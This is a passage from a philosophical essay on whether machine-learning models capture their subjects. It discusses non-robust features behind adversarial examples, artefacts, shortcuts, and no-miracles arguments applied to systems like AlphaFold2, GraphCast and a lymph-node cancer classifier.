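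They infer that shared patterns exist from the performance of a network that learned to find cancer in lymph-node slides from one Dutch hospital and remained accurate on slides from another. Here "shared" means common to those two hospitals. If both had bought scanners from the same manufacturer, the shared patterns would have included a quirk of the scanners as well as the tumours, and testing the network at a third hospital with different equipment might reveal the quirk. Pizzochero and Ratti grant that a model which works on more and more datasets is highly projectible, and that this may tempt people towards realism, but they take no position on whether it should.

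A pathologist who suspected the staining could look at the slides and see it. Networks also use patterns that nobody can see.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a network classify a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich, according to Communications of the ACM. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Many researchers first assumed that the networks had picked up noise in their training data. But an image altered to fool one network often fooled others with different weights and training data, which often gave it the same wrong label. If each network had memorised the noise in its own sample, we would not expect their errors to match.

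Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks agree because they have all learned the same faint but useful patterns. By a feature they mean any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define:

Useful: the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0

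Robustly useful: the average of y·f(x + δ) is at least γ, for some γ > 0, even when an attacker picks the worst small change δ for each image

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push its average correlation with the correct label below zero. Suppose a faint texture scores +0.3 on average for dogs and −0.3 for cats, so its usefulness, ρ, is 0.3. If invisible changes to the pixels can shift the score by 0.5, an attacker can lower the average dog's score to −0.2, which indicates a cat. Ilyas gave *Communications of the ACM* the contrasting example of a floppy ear, which still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels.

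The main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard classifier. For each training image, they then chose a different target class, adjusted the pixels within a small limit until the classifier assigned the image to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although anyone looking at it would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on only these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

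They chose the target classes in two ways. In one version, each image got a random target, so what a person could see in it had almost nothing to do with its label. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A classifier that relied on the visible content would then call ordinary dogs cats.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
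|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet groups larger photographs into a few broad kinds of animal. The fixed-target result is the most informative, even though its accuracies are the lowest, because visible content could only have lowered accuracy there. With random targets, a little visible content might leak into the labels, and Gabriel Goh found that a classifier could gain a small amount of accuracy from it.

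Ilyas and colleagues concluded that standard classifiers depend on highly predictive features that people cannot perceive. Training rewards only accuracy, so a tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over an equally predictive texture. On this account, adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image count as small. The account also explains why attacks carry over from one network to another. When the team trained five kinds of network on the images with fixed targets, the kinds that learned most from them were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

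Eric Wallace objected that the experiment was a case of distillation, in which what one model has learned is transferred to another. The first classifier had learned from correct labels, and the altered images transferred some of what it had learned to the second. According to Buckner, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information. This limited point seems right, because the second classifier could label photographs it had never seen and must have used something in them to do so.

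A more serious limit is that the test photographs came from the same collections as the training images. The experiment shows that the features generalise from one part of CIFAR-10 to another, but not whether they are features of dogs or products of how people collected and shrank the pictures. That difference could matter a great deal under distribution shift.

### Whether the features survive other ways of training

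Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that usefulness for classification is too weak a test. If someone stamps a meaningless mark on every picture of a dog, a classifier will learn to use the mark. They proposed that a really useful feature should help under several ways of training, including ones that never use labels.

Li and colleagues built one set of images that kept mainly the features a standard classifier uses, which are largely non-robust, and another that kept the features of a classifier hardened against attack. They trained networks on each set in four ways: supervised learning, which uses the labels; contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture; masked image modelling, which has it fill in missing patches; and diffusion, which has it remove added noise. They then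 fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal activations and measured its accuracy. They divided this by the accuracy the same training method reached on ordinary images, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the score.

| Features kept in the images | Lowest ratio, CIFAR-10 | Lowest ratio, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.134 |

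On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust features kept a ratio of 0.645 under supervised learning and lost most of their value only when networks were trained without labels. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", which are useful for one way of training but of little use for others.

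Li and colleagues also checked the claim that robust features are enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had found that networks trained normally on images with only robust features were much harder to fool. But under a stronger attack, such a network classified only about 12% of the images correctly. This suggests that the weakness does not come from the data alone.

The scores are striking, but they measure which patterns a training method picks up, and a method can miss a pattern that is present. Contrastive learning crops and recolours its pictures, which may wipe out a faint texture. A network trained to fill in missing patches gains little from learning details that barely affect the result. Because the score is the lowest of four ratios, a feature scores low if even one method fails to pick it up. Li and colleagues repeated the test with non-robust features extracted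 from the three label-free methods, and those did not transfer either. This rules out the simplest objection, that they had looked only at features tailored to labels. The result fits their reading, but it also fits the view that each method is sensitive to different faint patterns that are all really there.

Later work suggests that the category is less uniform than it first looked. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim of Ilyas and colleagues to medical images, where such features could influence a diagnosis. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots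 in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs, since Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed adversarial examples from which no useful classifier could be learned.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, though they say the field has reached no consensus. Superposition means that a network stores more concepts than it has units by letting them overlap, so a small push to many units at once can activate a concept that does not belong to the image. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the model was fooled, and training the model to resist attacks changed the superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only whether this training changed superposition. If they are right, a pattern can be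 predictive and still have strange effects because of how the network's concepts overlap.

### Buckner's theory of artefacts

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher, thinks that both sides in 2019 had overlooked a possibility. Critics called non-robust features noise, and defenders called them part of the inherent geometry of the data. His argument runs as follows:

1. Networks use features that predict the labels of new images and that people cannot make out. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues support this.
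2. These features are not random noise, because noise from one training set would not help with new images or fool other networks.
3. A pattern that is not noise may still not belong to the subject. It may be an artefact, a systematic and reproducible pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world.
4. Artefacts can carry predictive information, and they mislead people who do not know where they come from.
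5. A deep network transforms its input many times, so it could well produce artefacts of its own.
6. People can often spot an artefact in a photograph because they know what the scene looks like, but they have no such check on features they cannot perceive.

Buckner concludes that scientists need a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce. They could then sort these features and decide what each is good for, instead of throwing them away or trusting them as they stand.

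Lens flare is the homeliest of his examples. Bright light bounces around inside a camera lens and leaves spots on the picture. Someone who takes the spots for objects in the scene is mistaken, while someone who knows how they arise can infer that there was a strong light near the edge of the frame. The Doppler effect shows how much an understood artefact can reveal. A train approaches at 30 metres per second and sounds a horn with a pitch of 440 hertz. With sound travelling at 343 metres per second, a person on the platform hears

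440 × 343 / (343 − 30) ≈ 482 hertz

and then about 405 hertz once the train has passed. A naive listener concludes that the horn changed its note. A listener who knows the formula can work out the train's speed from the two pitches, and weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way to measure how fast something is approaching.

The same artefact can help with one task and spoil another. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Wherever the signal jumps, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump, which is called the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but no lower. In a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot marks the jumps clearly, which could help someone time the phases of each beat. But reading the heart's voltage off the same curve to set a pacemaker could lead to a serious mistake.

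The fifth premise is the weakest. Buckner supports it mainly by analogy and says only that such artefacts are possible and perhaps likely. His best evidence comes from early image-generating networks, which left a faint checkerboard pattern on their pictures. Researchers traced the pattern to the size of the steps in which the networks enlarged an image, then largely removed it with a different method of enlargement. This shows that networks can produce artefacts and that people can find out why, but not that a classifier's features arise in the same way.

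Buckner also takes seriously the possibility that networks may detect real features that people cannot. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and they see real contrasts in plumage that looks bland to us. If networks have a similar advantage, a scientist who dismissed their features as artefacts would be discarding facts about the world.

Buckner proposes triangulation as one way to tell real patterns from artefacts. Sociologists, who have no perfectly reliable method, study the same question with several imperfect ones and trust the results that recur. Machine learning researchers could likewise train very different models on the same data and treat a feature that only one kind of model finds as a likely artefact. Li and colleagues in effect ran such a test three years later, and by Buckner's criterion their result counts against non-robust features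 being real patterns. Buckner had warned, though, that triangulation is hard to use until researchers know which choices in building a network produce which features. If only one of four methods finds a feature, the feature may be an artefact of that method, or that method may be the only one sensitive enough to detect it.

Triangulation also misses artefacts of data collection when every method gets the same data, as the three that found the asthma rule did. A dozen methods would all find the staining pattern in the same slides, and only slides from another laboratory could show that it is an artefact. Researchers need different networks to detect artefacts of a network's own processing, and different data to detect artefacts of data collection.

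Buckner's other main proposal is a classification of features. It separates predictive features from the rest, then those people can recognise from those they cannot, and finally artefacts from patterns that only non-human processing detects. Goh had begun this work by describing two kinds of non-robust feature. "Ensembles" combine many weak signals into a useful one, and Buckner thinks science might want to keep them. "Containments" mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner compares containments to "grue", since a cleaner feature that predicts at least as well is always available. That feature can replace the containment without anyone having to solve Goodman's riddle.

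### Functional concept proxies

Buckner sorts patterns in the data, while Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, starts from what happens inside the network when it succeeds. He argues that networks do well in science because they develop functional concept proxies. These are parts of a network that give it abilities like those people get from concepts, but that fail in some circumstances, in ways that show they were not concepts.

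Boge requires fairly little of a concept. It must be stable but open to revision, usable when the thing it stands for is absent, and able to combine with other concepts. He borrows the example of a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third always as a threat. The dog seems to have ideas of particular animals and of roles, and to combine them in different ways. A network that labels cows correctly in thousands of photographs behaves as if it had the concept of a cow. If it then fails to recognise a cow on a beach, it had a proxy instead of the concept.

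The name of the problem in Boge's title comes from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to small, unintended movements by its questioners. Machine learning researchers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a model succeeds by using subtle features that do not hold beyond its training and test data. Boge describes the reverse case, in which a network trained on a huge and poorly understood dataset may develop a proxy for a feature that holds very widely but for which no human has a concept. The network would then be like a horse that really was smart but could not teach anyone what it knew. Boge points to AlphaFold2, which in 2020 predicted the shapes of two thirds of the test proteins to within experimental accuracy. A staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, had said that AlphaFold2's predecessor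 improved predictions without directly improving anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

A held-out test cannot distinguish a Clever Hans from an Actually Smart Hans, because the difference appears only when the data change. Boge's account adds something that an accuracy score leaves out, because it describes a proxy as a part of the network that does a particular job. A researcher can therefore ask under which conditions the proxy does that job, and look for the failures that distinguish it from a concept.

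### Shortcuts

The cow on the beach is the usual example of a shortcut, a regularity that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Lopez-Paz retells the story in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), crediting Beery and colleagues (2018). A developer wants a model to distinguish cows from camels. Most of the training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and a few show the reverse. The model reaches zero training error but misclassifies every new photograph of a cow on sand or a camel on grass. It has learned to label mostly green pictures as cows and mostly beige pictures as camels, and it has memorised each exception in the training data.

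Lopez-Paz hypothesises that models in general quickly find a simple pattern that fits most examples, then memorise the minority that contradicts it. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs fit the colour rule. Once the model has learned the rule, nearly all its remaining error comes from the other 50, and a large network can memorise those individually without learning what a cow looks like. It then has a perfect training score, which hides the shortcut. An ordinary held-out test with the same mix of backgrounds would show 95% accuracy, which many developers would accept. On a farm where half the cows stand on bare earth, the model would miss half the cows.

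Dennett's sender describes a frame in the same way, as a pattern followed by a list of exceptions. The colour rule and its exceptions take about 286 bits, while a full list of labels takes 1,000, so the link between grass and cows is a real pattern by Dennett's test. A rule about the animal's shape would need no exceptions, but it is much more complicated to learn from pixels.

Shortcuts and artefacts are different, although people often use the words interchangeably. A regularity is an artefact if it comes from the way the data were collected or processed, but whether it is a shortcut depends on the task.

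| Regularity | Task | Shortcut? | Artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows stand on grass | Name the animal | Yes | No |
| Cows stand on grass | Predict where cows graze | No | No |
| Dark slides contain cancer | Diagnose a new patient | Yes | Yes |
| A horn sounds higher as it approaches | Measure a train's speed | No | Yes |

Cows graze on grass, so the link between cows and grass in photographs has a real basis. It could still be partly an artefact if photographers preferred pretty meadows and the cows spent half their time in a barn.

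Shortcuts and artefacts also call for different remedies. A developer who suspects the colour rule can add many more pictures of cows on sand, so that the rule no longer predicts well, without knowing how cameras work. Knowing the cause of an artefact helps, because the laboratory can then standardise its dye or the analyst can correct for the artefact. Sometimes the artefact can itself serve as a measurement.

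Non-robust features are hard to place in this scheme. Li and colleagues call them shortcuts, Buckner suspects that some are artefacts, and both could be right about the same feature. Whether they are shortcuts depends on what the developer intended. A faint texture that helps is a legitimate part of the task if the aim was to label pictures from one collection as accurately as possible, but not if the aim was to recognise dogs by the things that make people call them dogs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) asks whether such features can also mislead standard classifiers on ordinary, unaltered photographs. If they can, developers would have to worry about them even without an attacker. A developer who knows that a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows can photograph a cow on a beach, but nobody can pick out by eye the photographs in which an invisible texture misleads the classifier.

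## Does predictive success show that a model has captured its subject?

When nobody can see which regularities a model uses, its record of correct outputs may be the only evidence that it has learned anything about its subject. Realists have long argued from the predictive success of scientific theories to their truth. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Realists argue that it would take extraordinary luck for a theory to keep predicting things nobody had observed if it were badly wrong about what lies behind the data, and that approximate truth explains such success without luck. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates two conclusions they draw from this, that our best theories are approximately true and that the unobserved things those theories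 name, such as electrons, exist.

Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, divides the reasoning from success to truth into two steps. The first goes from success to what van Fraassen calls empirical adequacy, which means being right about everything observable, and the second goes from empirical adequacy to truth. Someone who wants to use a model on new data needs only the first step, which constructive empiricists also have to take.

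### The base-rate objection

Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, objects that Putnam's reasoning commits the base-rate fallacy. Suppose a medical test gives the right result for 95% of people, whether they are sick or healthy. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* reports that when psychologists ask how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease, the most common answer is 95%. That is correct only if half the population has the disease. If one person in a thousand has it, then among 100,000 people the test is positive for 95 of the 100 who are sick and 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so fewer than 2% of those who test positive have the disease.

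Putnam's argument compares how often true and false theories succeed, but it leaves out how many theories are true to begin with. If true theories are rare, most successful theories could be false ones that succeeded by chance.

Sprenger works out how common they would have to be. Let h be the probability that a theory is empirically adequate before anyone knows how well it does, and let s′ be the probability that an inadequate theory succeeds. If adequate theories always succeed, then success makes a theory more likely adequate than not only when

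s′ < h / (1 − h)

Newton's mechanics and simple models of predators and prey are false but very useful, so Sprenger estimates s′ at about 1/4. The inequality then requires h above 1/5 (Sprenger's text gives 1/3, which does not follow). To satisfy it, a mild sceptic who starts with h at 5% would have to agree that inadequate theories succeed at most about 5% of the time, which no anti-realist who has read Laudan would accept.

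### Counting how often theories succeed

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a repair that starts from a whole field instead of a single theory. Scientists can count how many of the field's theories succeed, and that count carries information about how many are true. Write r for the share of theories that succeed, S for success and T for approximate truth. Then

r = P(S|T) · P(T) + P(S|not T) · (1 − P(T))

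which rearranges to

P(T) = (r − P(S|not T)) / (P(S|T) − P(S|not T))

In 2024, the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel gave an example in which most theories in a field fail, but a successful one is probably true. They supposed that 90% of true theories and 10% of false ones succeed, and that 30% of all theories succeed. The share of theories that are true is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 25%. Of every 1,000 theories, 250 are true and 225 of those succeed, along with 75 of the 750 false ones. A successful theory is therefore true with probability 225/300, or 75%.

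The result depends heavily on how easily a false theory can succeed. The 10% row in this table is theirs, and the other rows use the same formula with different values.

| Chance that a false theory succeeds | Share of theories that are true | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 88% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 14% | 43% |
| 25% | 8% | 23% |

If 25% of false theories succeed, only 77 of the 1,000 theories are true, and 231 of the 300 successes come from false ones. Trained models can often pass their tests for the wrong reason much more easily than this, as the asthma rule did on held-out data.

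The count can also mislead, because developers tend to publish the models that worked. In a field where 80% of published models succeed but only 30% of all trained models do, someone who puts 80% into the formula will conclude that a successful model has a 98% probability of being right, instead of 75%.

Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, doubts that a field's success rate can justify concluding that a model has captured its subject. Physicists use several models of the atomic nucleus that contradict one another, some assuming that the particles inside interact strongly and others that they hardly interact. Each model needs its own assumption to produce its correct predictions, so a realist can't drop the parts that conflict. At most one of a set of mutually contradictory models can be true, so if there are four, their average probability of being true is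 at most 25%, however often models in the field succeed.

This limit applies less directly to trained models. Two networks that use different features to recognise tumours may both be detecting something real. They contradict each other only when they give different answers for the same input, which may not happen until the data change.

A long record can strengthen the realist's case. Ludwig Fahrbach argued that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950 and that fundamental theories have been stable since then. Sprenger takes up this argument with a model in which a theory with many serious rivals is less likely to be right and less likely to last, so stability counts in a theory's favour. Suppose a theory has between zero and nine such rivals, with each number equally probable, and s′ is 1/4. The probability that the theory is adequate is then 62% given success alone, and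 82% given both success and decades of stability. Few trained models can build such a record, because developers usually replace them within a few years whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### The argument applied to AlphaFold2

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel argued that anyone who accepts the frequency-based argument for theories should also accept a version for AI. Their version changed only one phrase, replacing "is approximately true" with "accurately represents what its task is about". They claimed that the two arguments are either both sound or both unsound, without saying which, and noted that an anti-realist could use the AI version to discredit the original.

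Defenders of the argument from predictive success say it requires only that a network be accurate. To the objection that nothing in a network could be true because it contains no sentences, they reply that a map isn't a sentence either but can still be accurate to varying degrees.

Some philosophers also hold that one thing represents another only if somebody intends it to, and a network has no intentions. The three replied with theories of mind that many realists already accept. On these theories, a brain state represents something because of its causes, structure or function, and nobody inside the head has to interpret it. A network's state could represent something in the same way.

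Human scientists don't predict from theory alone. When Le Verrier calculated the position of Neptune, he used Newton's laws together with observations, simplifications and the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule for the spacing of the planets. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore credit the entire apparatus behind a successful prediction with being broadly accurate. On this view, a network's success could be credited in the same way, even if the network seems to have no theory.

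This last reply makes the conclusion less useful to anyone who has to extrapolate. The Titius–Bode law fits Uranus well, but it puts the next planet at about 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Neptune orbits at about 30. Le Verrier's prediction succeeded even though it relied on this law. An astronomer who trusted every assumption behind the prediction because it had succeeded would have kept using the law.

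Rowbottom and colleagues' main example was AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. One part compares a protein's sequence of amino acids with evolutionary relatives and known structures to estimate which amino acids lie close together. Another part turns that estimate into positions in space and refines them repeatedly. In the 2020 competition, where entrants did not know the measured structures, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. They reasoned that AlphaFold2 would have been very unlikely to do so well if it had systematically misrepresented the geometry of proteins.

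A critic could reply that training explains the success, since developers kept adjusting the system until it worked. One response to this objection uses an analogy from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin. Hard qualifying rounds explain why the players in a Wimbledon final are good, but not why a particular finalist is good, which depends on her strokes and her fitness. Training similarly explains how DeepMind came to have a successful system, but not why that system succeeds. AlphaFold2 would predict just as well if it had appeared on the company's servers without any training, so an explanation of its success has to refer to what it now contains.

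That seems right, but it doesn't settle what the contents accurately represent. AlphaFold2 could represent which shapes go with which families of sequences without representing the forces that fold a protein. Either kind of representation would explain its results on natural proteins, but the two could lead to different predictions for a mutation that upsets the balance of forces while leaving the family resemblance almost intact. Rowbottom and colleagues acknowledged that a system's target is not always obvious, and they did not try to estimate the two likelihoods for AlphaFold2.

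### Quasi-representations

In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) now defend a weaker conclusion than the one from 2024. They infer only that a successful system contains hidden quasi-representations, which would count as representations if they were *about* something. A pebble that happens to have the outline of Ireland is not about Ireland, but a sailor could still use it to find Galway. In a network, the match comes from training rather than chance. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel consider the new conclusion more plausible because it claims less, and they say that selective realists and anti-realists can both accept it.

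They illustrate it with GraphCast, a global weather forecasting model that Google DeepMind published in 2023. Neural weather models suit the argument because their builders put so little meteorology into them. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes an earlier set of 32 networks that were built with almost no scientific knowledge about the weather but forecast only slightly worse than a leading physical model. A realist will infer that such networks must have found some of the relevant structure in the data.

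How well predictive success shows that a model has captured its subject depends on what counts as a successful forecast. In *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts*, Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) warn that standard error scores are little guide to whether these systems reproduce the physically consistent structures behind severe weather. A forecast that blurs a storm can have a lower average error than one that draws the storm correctly but puts it 100 kilometres too far east, so a model can score well without representing storms properly.

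*The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, 2026) reports that GraphCast and Aurora, a similar model from Microsoft, both adjust large-scale features of the weather in their early layers and smaller ones later. Preliminary slides from a workshop at the European weather centre ECMWF compare which situations the two models treat as similar. Their agreement ranged from about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes to about 0.8 in the tropics, while different versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95. The slides tentatively conclude that AI weather models share one underlying description of reality. But the two models learned from overlapping weather records, and any artefact in those records could have led both to the same description.

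Quasi-representation is a cautious idea, which makes it less helpful for extrapolation. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) reserves the term "scientific representation" for representations that license inferences from a model to its subject. A forecaster who accepts that GraphCast contains *some* quasi-representation of the atmosphere can explain its past success, but does not yet know whether the matching part would still match in a warmer climate. An instrumentalist can accept this explanation and remain just as wary of using GraphCast to forecast next century's weather.

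### Prediction and accommodation

Pizzochero and Ratti question an earlier step in the argument, that trained models make predictions in the sense realists need. Philosophers distinguish predicting evidence from accommodating it. General relativity implied that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by a certain angle, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition measured an angle close to it. If Einstein had adjusted his theory to fit the measurement, the agreement would have been less impressive.

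Philosophers disagree about what makes evidence new. Imre Lakatos required that nobody knew of it when the theorist built the theory, while Elie Zahar required only that the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years before general relativity, so it could count as a prediction of the theory only on Zahar's criterion, and only if Einstein had not tailored the theory to it.

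Pizzochero and Ratti adopt a definition like Zahar's from Roger White, who compared theorising to taking a theory off a shelf that holds every possible theory. Training closely fits this comparison because it selects one function from all those a network could compute. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise.

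Taken literally, this would make every correct answer about an unseen input a prediction, but they argue that it does not, because training selects for patterns rather than individual inputs. A new slide from the same hospital has the same patterns as the training slides, so a correct answer about it is still an accommodation. A slide from another hospital shares some of those patterns and has others of its own, so a correct answer about it is part accommodation and part prediction. A pure prediction would need an input that shared no patterns with the training data, and the model could then be correct only by luck.

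Einstein's theory might seem to fail the same test, since gravity bends starlight and had also shaped the data he already had. They reply that principles such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration also constrained his theory, and did not come from the data it was meant to fit. In their view, the constraints on a trained model are generic and include almost no knowledge of the subject.

### The lymph-node network

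Their experiment used the image classifier ResNet18 to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They trained it from random initial weights on up to 32,000 image patches from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They tested it on two slides they had held back and on all 34,904 patches from Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital, which prepares and stains its tissue differently. The average AUC over five training runs was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

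To measure how far a correct output was a prediction, they turned to the network's last internal layer before its answer. This layer describes each patch x with 512 numbers, which they scaled to form a vector z(x) of length 1. The prediction score is

S(x) = (1/√2) · (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖z(x) − z(xⱼ)‖

where x₁ to xₖ are the k training patches whose vectors lie nearest. In words, it is the average distance to the k nearest training patches. Dividing by √2 makes the largest possible score 1, because none of the 512 numbers is negative and two such vectors can be at most a right angle apart. A score near 0 indicates accommodation and a score near 1 prediction.

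With k set to 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct outputs and 0.19 for incorrect ones, equivalent to angles of about 9 and 15 degrees. Nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. Among correct outputs at k = 100, the network's confidence fell as the score rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most correct outputs are largely accommodations, and that the network does worst where it comes closest to predicting.

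They then checked a larger model, Meta's 650-million-parameter protein language model ESM-2, published in 2023. They took 300 proteins whose database entries date from 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the model fill them in. The full training set was too large to process, so they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older sequences. Adding the remaining sequences could only have lowered the scores.

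| Correct outputs | Median score, k = 1 | Median score, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, held-out slides from the first hospital | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Lymph nodes, second hospital | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| ESM-2, proteins added in 2026 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

They argue that this creates a dilemma for realists who apply the no-miracles argument to AI. If success means novel prediction in the strict sense, trained models almost never achieve it, so the argument does not apply. If success means correct answers about unseen inputs, a model can achieve it by learning one hospital's practices, without capturing its subject. Realists can insist on success under a large distribution shift, but those successes are still mostly accommodations, which training explains without any appeal to realism.

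### Does the dilemma hold?

The strict definition of prediction is too demanding to be a problem for realists, who can reasonably require less of a model. Under that definition, even a model that had captured its subject perfectly could not reliably make a pure prediction, because a correct answer about an input with wholly unfamiliar patterns would always be luck.

AlphaFold2 is also evidence against the claim that only generic constraints shape trained models. Its designers built in the assumption that evolutionarily related proteins fold alike, as well as geometric rules that any possible arrangement of atoms must obey. By the standard Pizzochero and Ratti apply to Einstein, the part of a correct answer that comes from these constraints is closer to prediction.

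The other side of the dilemma depends on the claim that training explains success after a shift. Leplin's point about the tennis players applies to this claim. Training on slides from Radboud explains why the network does well on Radboud slides, but it explains success at Canisius Wilhelmina only if the network picked up something that the two hospitals' slides have in common, which is what a modest realist wanted to establish. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that correct answers at the second hospital raise confidence that the network has found the patterns of cancer. They and the realist almost entirely agree about what the evidence supports, though they disagree about whether to call this a no-miracles argument.

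Even so, the realist gets less from the argument than Putnam promised, because the two hospitals' slides may have more in common than cancer.

The prediction score adds little to their case because it measures distance inside the network whose reliability is in question. If a classifier tells cows from camels by colour, it will place a camel on grass close to the training photographs of cows. The score will be close to 0, and the classifier will confidently give the wrong answer. Anyone looking at the picture can see the shift, but the classifier's internal description leaves out everything that has changed.

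A low score can also mean that the network has achieved what realists hope for. A network that had learned to ignore the dye and respond to the cells would place slides from both hospitals close together. The held-out slides from Radboud and the slides from Canisius Wilhelmina got almost the same scores. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence of accommodation, but the figures are consistent with either a small change in the slides or a large change that the network ignores, rightly or wrongly. A measure of how the slides differ that did not come from the network under test would help distinguish these possibilities.

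The link with confidence is also partly built in, because the network's answer is a simple function of the same 512 numbers used to compute the score. Healthy and cancerous training patches form two dense arcs, so a patch that lands between the arcs is both far from its neighbours and close to the boundary between the two answers. With ESM-2, the problem is instead that each protein gets one score, averaged over all its amino acids, so an easy gap and a hard gap in the same protein count as equally familiar. Averages over hundreds of amino acids may also look alike whatever the protein, so it would help to know how a scrambled sequence scores.

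High scores are associated with errors, but they do not make success unlikely. Suppose the lymph-node network labelled 88% of 10,000 patches correctly, an invented figure. About one in ten correct outputs scored 0.21 or more, so at least 880 of the 8,800 correct outputs would score above 0.19. About 600 of the 1,200 errors would also score above 0.19, so correct answers would outnumber errors among the less familiar patches.

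The experiment is also a small test of distribution shift. Both hospitals are in Nijmegen, and the thousands of patches came from only ten slides per hospital. The spread of 0.01 around the second hospital's AUC measures variation between training runs, not between hospitals. During training, the program randomly changed the patches' brightness and colour, which teaches a network to rely less on exact shades. Some of the robustness to a new stain may therefore come from the researchers' knowledge that shade should not matter.

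### How much a success should count

Both the base-rate objection and the dispute over accommodation lead to the same practical question: how likely would this success have been if the model had *not* captured its subject? Bayes's theorem turns the answer into a number. The odds that the model has captured its subject, multiplied by

P(success | captured) / P(success | not captured)

give the odds after the test.

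Suppose there is a 25% chance that a cancer-detecting network responds to the shape and arrangement of cells, and a 75% chance that it relies on the exact shades that tumours take on in one laboratory's dye. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Test that the network passes | Chance of passing if it uses shape | Chance of passing if it uses shade | Chance that it uses shape, after passing |
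|---|---|---|---|
| New slides from the same laboratory | 95% | 95% | 25% |
| Slides from a laboratory with a similar dye | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Slides on which healthy cells have the shades tumours had before | 90% | 5% | 86% |

Testing on new slides from the same laboratory, however many, does not change the odds that the network relies on shade. It can still show that the network will work in that laboratory, which may be all a user needs. Slides from a laboratory with a similar dye provide a little evidence, and the result at Canisius Wilhelmina is probably about that strong. Ten more laboratories with the same dye would not provide ten times as much evidence, because a network that relies on shade would tend to succeed at all of them or fail at all of them.

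A model's success can be strong evidence even when it is not a pure prediction. On the slides with reversed shades, the cells still have the familiar shapes that training selected for, so a correct answer is partly an accommodation. It is strong evidence because a network that relied on shade would almost certainly have failed. For AlphaFold2, a protein with no close relative among the known structures is a better test than another member of a familiar family, even if the competition's organisers kept both structures secret.

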